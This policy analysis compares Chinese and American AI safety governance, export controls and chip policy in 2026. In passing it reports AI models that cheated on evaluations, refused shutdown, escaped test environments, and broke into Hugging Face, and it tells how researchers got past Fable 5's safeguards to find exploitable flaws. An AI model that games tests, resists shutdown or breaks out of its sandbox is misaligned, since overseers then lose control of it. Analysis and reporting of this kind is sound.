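In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in a magazine essay that shows how broad China's idea of security is. According to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first was hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. The others were AI-assisted hacking, leaks of sensitive data through foreign AI products, foreign technology controls,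 laws that lag behind the technology, and warfare. Loss of control was not one of his six headings. An American official could have written the passage on hacking, but officials in Washington would hardly consider political rumours a matter of AI safety.

Officials combine this doctrine with an instruction to "coordinate development and security". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that Beijing puts equal emphasis on the two and holds to "the bottom line of security", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The formula doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict, so officials can cite security to support testing before release or development to support quicker approval.

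Development also counts as security, since a country that depends on foreign chips is vulnerable. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) reported Chen's complaint that certain countries use national security as a pretext to limit others' access to advanced equipment. The day after Chen's complaint, Chinese standards experts published version 3.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, points out that the framework classes supply-chain cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. American chip controls therefore appear in the same document as faulty models, and a company that switches to Chinese chips can call the switch a safety measure. State media make the same connection, with Global Times' *China advances global AI governance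 on all fronts* describing computing power as "the cornerstone of AI development and governance".

Like the American race argument, the Chinese argument can turn faster development into a security duty, but it is more about not depending on a rival than about finishing first.

### What word counts can and can't show

Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) tried to measure how differently governments use the vocabulary of safety. They compared official texts from China, the United States and the European Union from 2023 to 2025, including laws, executive orders and strategies. They used software to record which terms appeared within the same 15 words.

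Common words share windows by accident, so the researchers corrected for frequency with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 1 if the two terms only occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often. For *anquan* and "stability", the reported figures imply about 6,200 windows. *Anquan* appeared in 2,294 of them and "stability" in 135, so about 50 windows would be expected to contain both by chance. In fact 128 did, which gives a score of 0.242.

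Guo and Zhang then drew a network for each government, with links between associated terms. The table shows the leading American and Chinese terms.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Terms linked to the most others | risk (0.388), AI (0.367), right (0.367), privacy (0.347) | *anquan* (0.286), AI (0.245), model (0.225) |
| Terms linked to other influential terms | education (0.437), employment (0.401), finance (0.401) | generated or synthetic content (0.484), labels (0.460), content (0.421) |
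| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan*, by NPMI | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Some researchers conclude that American officials treat safety as an engineering property, while in China *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in practice means maintaining social order. If so, governments that sign a joint statement on AI safety may be promising to control different things.

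The counts are too small to support such a strong conclusion. If the window moves forward one word at a time, as the counts suggest, a word used once falls into 15 windows, so the 135 windows containing "stability" would come from only nine uses. The American result is weaker because "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows, so each link to safety apparently rests on a single use of the word. "Stability" ranks only slightly above "testing", and someone who started from "testing" could describe Chinese policy as technical quality control.

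Guo and Zhang call *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", a "super-node" that connects technical terms to political ones. But "safety" in the American network is linked to just as large a share of the other terms (0.286), though one would expect *anquan* to have more links because it covers two English words. *Anquan* also rarely lies on the shortest path between two other terms, scoring 0.051 on this measure against 0.298 for "R&D".

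The choice of texts also affects the results. Guo and Zhang's example of an American text is Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, and the prominence of privacy, education and employment suggests that Biden-era documents shaped the American results. China's high scores for "labels" and "content" are probably due largely to 2025 rules that require labels on AI-generated material. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ.

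The study does support the more modest claim that content and the companies that supply it are prominent in Chinese AI policy, which agrees with the order of Chen's list. This probably does not stop the two countries from understanding each other. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how they frame and rank them, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

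### From the 2023 rules to the 2026 standards

China's first binding rules for generative AI were mainly about content. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft requiring AI-generated content to be true and accurate. If a model produced something illegal, the developer had to retrain it within three months to prevent a recurrence. Every public service needed a security assessment before launch.

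The final Interim Measures, which seven agencies issued in July, were much milder. Developers only had to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The measures dropped the three-month deadline and a specific fine, exempted research and internal company use, and applied the assessment to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. But providers still had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incited people to subvert the state.

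In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) connect such flexibility with the shock of ChatGPT. They find that since 2017, Chinese leaders have repeatedly loosened control and used technology to promote growth when they felt technologically vulnerable, then tightened control again once they felt strong. In 2023, leaders wanted Chinese companies to catch up with OpenAI.

Frontier risks entered official documents in September 2024, when the AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledged that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "preventing loss of control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A commentary on the regulator's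 website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

Version 3.0, dated 14 September 2026, is more practical. It discusses models that cheated on evaluations or refused shutdown commands, and adds a five-level risk scale. OhmyNews compares the document's treatment of AI agents to personnel management: each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, a human approves its riskier actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. These would be sensible precautions against loss of control in any country, and none depends on communist ideology.

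But the framework is guidance, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, attributes it to the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which worked under the CAC's direction. Companies still have reasons to follow it, since the CAC can cause them difficulties in other ways.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding. Its article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article again pairs development with security, but it does not specify which tests developers must run. *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, published by Global Times, reported that a comprehensive AI law was still in preparation.

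In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies expect developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have started drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse said would be the first in the world.

Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, made the broadest promise on 3 November, when he said the commission was speeding up work on legislation covering the whole life of an AI model, from data and computing power to use. The legislation would include safety standards and ethical guidelines, and would require developers and operators to disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. These rules are not in force, and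 the Vietnamese site Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* adds that companies would get transition periods to ease compliance.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Main relevance to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Content limits; security assessment for services that could sway the public |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Guidance | Describes risks, including loss of control, and recommends safeguards |
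| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding but general | Commits the state to AI risk monitoring and supervision |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance; mandatory standard in draft | Detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour |
| Lifecycle legislation (November 2026) | Planned | Safety standards; disclosure of accidents and vulnerabilities |

China's binding rules deal mostly with content, and its detailed advice on dangerous models is mostly voluntary. A mandatory agent standard would be the first important exception.

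### Who is in charge?

The CAC has the most visible role. It controls online content, led the 2023 rules and supervises the safety framework. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, directs industrial policy and is now promising lifecycle rules, so its officials must both promote and restrain AI companies.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes technical standards. One of its vice ministers said in August that China had produced nearly 200 key standards for AI and was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The number of standards is a poor measure of safety, because most Chinese national standards are recommendations and many AI standards concern compatibility or industrial use.

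The Ministry of State Security views AI largely in terms of foreign threats. Chen wants a supervision platform for AI security and closer oversight of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military applications. If his ministry gained a larger role, AI safety work might get more attention from senior leaders, but outsiders would probably learn less about the results.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the American and British institutes, at least in name. Its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*, the reverse of the English order. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of universities and research institutes, centred on Tsinghua University, that launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its leading figures include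 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

Several of these people have warned about catastrophic risks for years, and CnAISDA gives them a better platform. But its main job is to represent China abroad, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself. They think the government supported it largely to take part in international discussions, though a speech by Xi suggested the group might also be influencing leaders at home.

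### Did officials ask laboratories to hold back models?

One report suggests that Chinese officials may be ready to go much further. In a Project Syndicate commentary carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write, without naming a source, that the government sent representatives of the CAC and the planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

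Reuters had described a different kind of discussion in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended talks with the authorities about restricting overseas access to advanced Chinese models and punishing the theft of AI technology more severely. The aim was to protect national security and keep control of the technology. Lee and Hedlin may be referring to other meetings, or they may have mistaken talks about exports for talks about safety. Until someone names a participant or publishes a document, it would be wrong to count this as a Chinese limit on dangerous releases.

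For open models, national security and AI safety controls can have the same effect, because a ban on overseas access would rule out publishing the weights at all. Some of the concerns also overlap. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, draft export controls from October 2026 would bar companies from exporting AI that is good at escaping test environments or copying itself. These controls might keep a dangerous model off the internet, but Chinese customers could still use it.

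An industry plan is a better example of safety limits. Lee and Hedlin report that Z.ai and Concordia AI are preparing a scheme that sorts models into three groups. Developers could publish "green" models in full, would release "yellow" models in stages with access for vetted researchers, and would hold back "red" models until a review was complete.

### Much power, few testers

The Chinese government has powers over technology companies that American officials lack. In 2023, for example, it held back Baidu's chatbot without a court case or a vote. Legal power can give the government access to a frontier model, but deciding whether the model is dangerous also takes specialists and computing power, which legal power doesn't provide.

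Lee and Hedlin think China hasn't brought the necessary technical skill and authority together in one place. Oversight is split among the CAC, the planning commission, the industry and science ministries and other agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that can't make a company hand over its strongest model, let alone its internal logs. The United States has nearly the opposite problem, with a specialised testing centre that has little money and no power to compel anyone.

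Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), acknowledged an urgent need to improve routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website 央广网, quotes him and explains that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Without skilled third parties and regulators, only the companies' self-assessments would be left.

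Singer and colleagues found that several members of CnAISDA, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had done substantial work on evaluating models. Chinese evaluations range from checking for answers that damage the country's image to checking whether a model would help make dangerous chemicals. These tasks are technically similar, because in both a tester searches for wordings that get past a model's safeguards. Work funded for censorship could therefore help prevent serious misuse. It would help less with an agent that deceives its operator, because a tester would have to watch what the agent does over a long task as well as read its answers.

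Testing in China is spread across several bodies, so there is no single budget to compare with those of the American and British institutes. Published results are a rough substitute. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a very large open model from China, bypassed the British institute's testing environment. Chinese testers may also have found the problem, but the public heard about it from abroad.

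### Durable control or strategic leniency?

Chinese restrictions should last longer than American ones. No newly elected president can revoke them on taking office, companies can't fund campaigns against the officials who wrote them, and courts don't overrule the Party. If China's leaders decided that pre-release testing was essential, they could require it for decades despite the drawbacks.

The Chinese Communist Party kept its limits on political content both when Chinese companies were behind OpenAI in 2023 and when DeepSeek caught up in 2025. Complying takes developers time and money, and it makes chatbots less useful. Commercial pressure and a rival's progress often undo safety measures in the United States, but they evidently weren't enough to remove China's censorship rules.

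Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, is less impressed by Chinese AI regulation. In an article on its promise and perils, she argues that measures such as the 2023 rules give the public little protection and mostly signal to companies, investors and local governments that Beijing wants the industry to grow. She calls this approach strategically lenient. It may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but regulators could fall so far behind that an accident happens before they act.

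Even China's tougher actions may have had an industrial purpose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that the government used its campaign against internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI and driverless cars. If she is right, the campaign is not evidence that Beijing would be equally hard on AI developers, who are already doing what it wants.

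The changes to the 2023 rules are evidence for both sides. Officials wanted companies to catch up, and within three months they softened the duties on accuracy and retraining but kept the political limits. The Party's control therefore seems to make restrictions last when they protect the Party. There is much less reason to expect a rule that protects the public from a faulty model to last, especially if it slows a company that Beijing sees as strategically important.

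This comparison has a weakness, because China had no binding rules on loss of control to soften in 2023. Its leaders might come to see an uncontrollable AI as a threat to their own power, and they would then protect safety as they protect censorship. They have some reason to take this view, since an AI that disobeys its developer will not obey the Party either. Xi's remarks and the successive frameworks suggest that the view is becoming more common.

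The plans of November 2026 are ambiguous. Compulsory disclosure of accidents would be a real constraint and would go further than American federal law. But the planning commission also promised industry-specific "sandboxes", where companies can experiment and make mistakes under supervision, and it wants to keep encouraging open models. Singer and Sheehan's pattern doesn't give a clear forecast either. Confidence in Chinese models should lead to tighter control, but a weak economy should make leaders reluctant to burden a growing industry. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan noted that these two pressures were in conflict for the first time since 2017.

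So far, Zhang's account explains the treatment of frontier AI better than the idea of firm Party control does. Zhang's account would look much weaker if the agent standard took effect, regulators used it to stop the release of a leading Chinese model, and they stood by that decision after an American competitor moved ahead.

### The effect of American race language

Some people in China argue for stricter safeguards, and American officials may be making their work harder. The most direct evidence is still the complaint about Trump's AI Action Plan that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai. The complaint is believable, but it comes from one person at one meeting.

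Singer and colleagues give a more systematic account, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They list hawkish attitudes in both countries and the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities among the obstacles to CnAISDA's cooperation with Americans. Within China, however, they think CnAISDA's main difficulty is that Chinese leaders care most about economic growth, which would be true whatever American politicians said.

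Abiri argues more broadly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that talk of a race limits regulatory ambition in China as well as the United States. The softening of the 2023 rules is consistent with this. But Chinese officials were reacting to ChatGPT, which showed how far ahead OpenAI was, and they would probably have been just as worried if no American had mentioned a race. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the softening was due to American talk of a race and how much to American technology.

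The order of events counts against the strongest version of the claim. Two months after the Action Plan came out, the CAC released a framework with a sharper warning about loss of control. In September 2026 Trump again cited China as a reason not to slow down, yet Chinese officials still published version 3.0 and announced lifecycle rules in November. The rules might have been stricter or come sooner if tensions had been lower. To find out, researchers would have to compare successive drafts or interview the people who wrote them, but Chinese agencies do most of this work in private.

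American warnings about AI can also make work harder for Chinese safety advocates when paired with warnings about China. When American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Dario Amodei also presented China as one of the great dangers. Guo Jiakun replied that alarmism, confrontation and unfair competition would only hinder global governance, according to Ámbito's *China se distanció de las alarmas de EEUU sobre la IA*. A Chinese scientist who repeated the executives' warning could easily appear to support a plan to hold China back. Even so, China's official position acknowledged the danger, as Guo also called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

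American AI systems may have helped these advocates more than American speeches have hurt them. Chen cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as reasons to strengthen AI security, although he was thinking of attacks on China's infrastructure, not failures in Chinese models. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, came closer to the advocates' own concern. On 1 September, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, she called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

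## Have restrictions justified by national security lasted?

The United States and China both defend their export controls as security measures, and some have been in place long enough to show whether such restrictions last. The American limits on selling AI chips to China date from 2022 and have stayed in place through a change of president. But officials have rewritten them so often that it is unclear how much of the original policy remains.

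### The chip rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the official purpose was to keep China from using them to modernise its armed forces. Transformer attributes the policy partly to a fear that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. The second reason was more fragile because several of Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was near.

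The first rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, which is roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size. BIS also required licences for exports to more than 40 countries, to stop dealers from reselling chips to China, and said it wanted the controls to "remain durable".

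A week before Biden left office, BIS went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, set quotas for many countries and, for the first time, controlled the export of advanced model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Just before the deadline, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule, but they left the older limits on China in place.

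### The H20 and H200 reversals

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, according to HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee*.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which performs about six times as well as the H20, but kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent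 laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

China's government then held up deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026) reported that by May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips and wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. China's planning commission now approves each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each. Together, that was about 5% of the 400,000 or more that they and Alibaba had permission to buy.

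Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them to China but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET pointed out that China had largely refused deliveries even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

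Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia can't have sold all of them in that quarter, since $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Neither figure shows how many chips Chinese developers are using, and the number on the mainland appears to be in the tens of thousands.

### Closing the rental route

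Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies trained models in data centres there.

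On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. This is a strict limit, since developers trained models of GPT-4's generation on clusters of roughly 10,000 chips and American laboratories now use over 100,000. Exporters also need licences to send chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

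The rule may be vulnerable in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had asked Congress to extend its authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording prohibited such rentals all along, which would give a company that relied on the earlier advice an obvious complaint.

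| Date | American measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | In force, with many changes |
| October 2023 | Performance-density test; licences for more countries | In force, with exceptions for older chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, including control of model weights | Never enforced; BIS rescinded it in November 2026 |
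| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Reportedly in force since 19 November; existing operators have 90 days to get a licence |

### Trade, revenue or dependence?

Both governments have clearly suspended some controls as part of trade bargaining. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). China suspended its own security controls on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the same month, and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Global Times, *China to continue suspending export controls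 of dual-use items*, 2026). Neither government evidently considered these controls vital to national survival, since both were willing to suspend them for a truce.

Bargaining explains the H200 decision less well. Trump announced it after a summit with Xi Jinping, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had negotiated for them. The decision also followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is the version of the race argument in which the United States wins if the world, including China, depends on its chips.

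Trump also presented the 25% charge as a benefit to taxpayers. On the latest quarter's sales, it would raise about $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour. The revenue probably made the sales easier to defend at home, but it is too small to be a convincing reason for changing the policy.

The November 2026 rule suggests that Trump's officials disagree. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about Commerce's delays in restricting some Nvidia exports. Huang, who had done much to open the Chinese market, had resigned the week before. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that a dispute over Nvidia had led officials to examine the controls more closely.

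Officials issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so fear of spoiling a summit doesn't always prevent a restriction. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. When journalists asked about the split among his advisers, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* adds that he suggested selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Under that plan, the control would last indefinitely but cover only the newest chips.

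The restrictions will soon be tested again. The trade truce is due to expire in January, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China will try to stop further controls by negotiating with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

### Have the controls bought time for safety?

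The best evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers is how much computing power those developers use. ChinaTalk (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Colville puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10²⁶, five times as much. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. He expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but the company's repeated failures to train a model on Huawei chips are consistent with it.

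Huang thinks the controls have backfired because they "spurred China's innovation" in chips. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 partly supports him, since a government with no domestic alternative would surely have let the chips in. But China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, and Liang's complaint suggests that the industry still can't meet demand. A better objection is that Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones in the summer of 2026 despite the controls, partly because their developers rented chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. The controls also reduce American companies' sales and invite China to retaliate by restricting supplies that American industry needs.

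Even if the controls have slowed China, the delay helps safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States use part of its lead to make AI controllable, but there is little sign that the chip controls have led anyone to do this. American developers paused some of their training in 2026, but they were reacting to accidents with their own models. Trump's officials describe the American lead as something to extend, and a government that tells its companies they must stay ahead also gives them a reason not to use the lead for caution.

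Chip restrictions may have helped software defence a little. If they delay Chinese open models from reaching a dangerous level of hacking skill, companies and hospitals have longer to repair their systems. But researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own export controls on AI. Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying the aims were to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

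The ministries want to ban some exports outright and require licences for others.

| Treatment in the draft | Main AI examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI that is very good at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself; models trained on the most sensitive national data; frontier agents for military or core government work |
| Licence required | The core technology of frontier models; AI that finds and exploits software flaws; designs for AI chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
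| No licence required | Foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites or online services; technology that is already public |

A frontier model would need a licence if it met any of three criteria. The first is training with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the Biden administration used first. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached it. The second is having at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights). ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above that threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is ranking in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance, safety or number of users.

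The size test probably matters most for now. Many Chinese developers are short of chips, so they build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task. These models take relatively little computing to train, so a limit on computing alone would not cover them. But a company could also avoid the size test by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters.

Open models could avoid most delays. The ministries promise "automatic licensing" for open-source releases in the restricted category, and a spokesperson described the procedure as reporting an export and then carrying it out. China has never used automatic licences for technology. Colville notes that they usually take ten working days for imported goods, and he thinks the government mainly wants to monitor open releases. The government would still gain a way to delay or block them later.

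Automatic licensing would not apply to prohibited AI, so a developer could not publish a model that was too good at attacking computers. But AI that finds and exploits software flaws would need only a licence, while AI that is very good at running malicious code would be banned. The same model may well do both, so officials would have to decide which rule applied.

The draft is meant to protect technology as much as to prevent harm. It covers chip designs, solar panels and gene therapies, and ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly intellectual property protection. Xi has argued since at least 2020 that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security. The tests for frontier models measure how advanced a model is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

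### Draft and law

Only one part of Announcement 48 has legal force so far. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including under unfinished deals. The duty applies to selling the technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. The last of these would cover deals like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese regulators forced the companies to undo that deal after a security review. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim duty, and thinks the ministry is collecting information before it decides what to license.

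The bans and licences are still proposals. The ministries took comments for about a month, and on 17 November the Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Beijing is still willing to impose such controls. At the end of November it placed new ones on advanced robots, also citing national security, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

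The waiting period creates a perverse incentive for developers worried about the new controls to publish large models quickly, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public.

### Did the proposal make Chinese developers more careful?

Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, so users can't download and modify the full version. Before releasing Hy4 in November, Tencent weakened the model's ability to attack systems and improved its ability to defend them. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

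These releases followed a proposal to ban exports of AI that can attack infrastructure, government networks or military targets, so the developers may have been preparing for the rule. But the timing is the only evidence of a link, and the companies had other reasons. In August, two months before the announcement, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". American developers were also restricting their most capable cyber models.

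Alibaba's decision to keep the weights private is the hardest to interpret, because it makes misuse harder but also makes customers pay Alibaba to use the model. The government had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba and others by July, so official pressure may have begun well before Announcement 48. The proposal probably reinforced a change that was already under way, but confirming this would require internal documents or an explanation from the companies.

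The change will have limits whatever its cause. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing hacking material from a model's training data a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but warns that no method eliminates the risk. People who have a model's weights can also train it further to restore some of what its developer removed.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

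The United States has also used export controls against one of its own developers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government cited national-security authorities but did not explain its concern in detail. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

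Because of the order, Americans also lost access to both models. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, and the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.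 Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison with other models is fair, because removing a single model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

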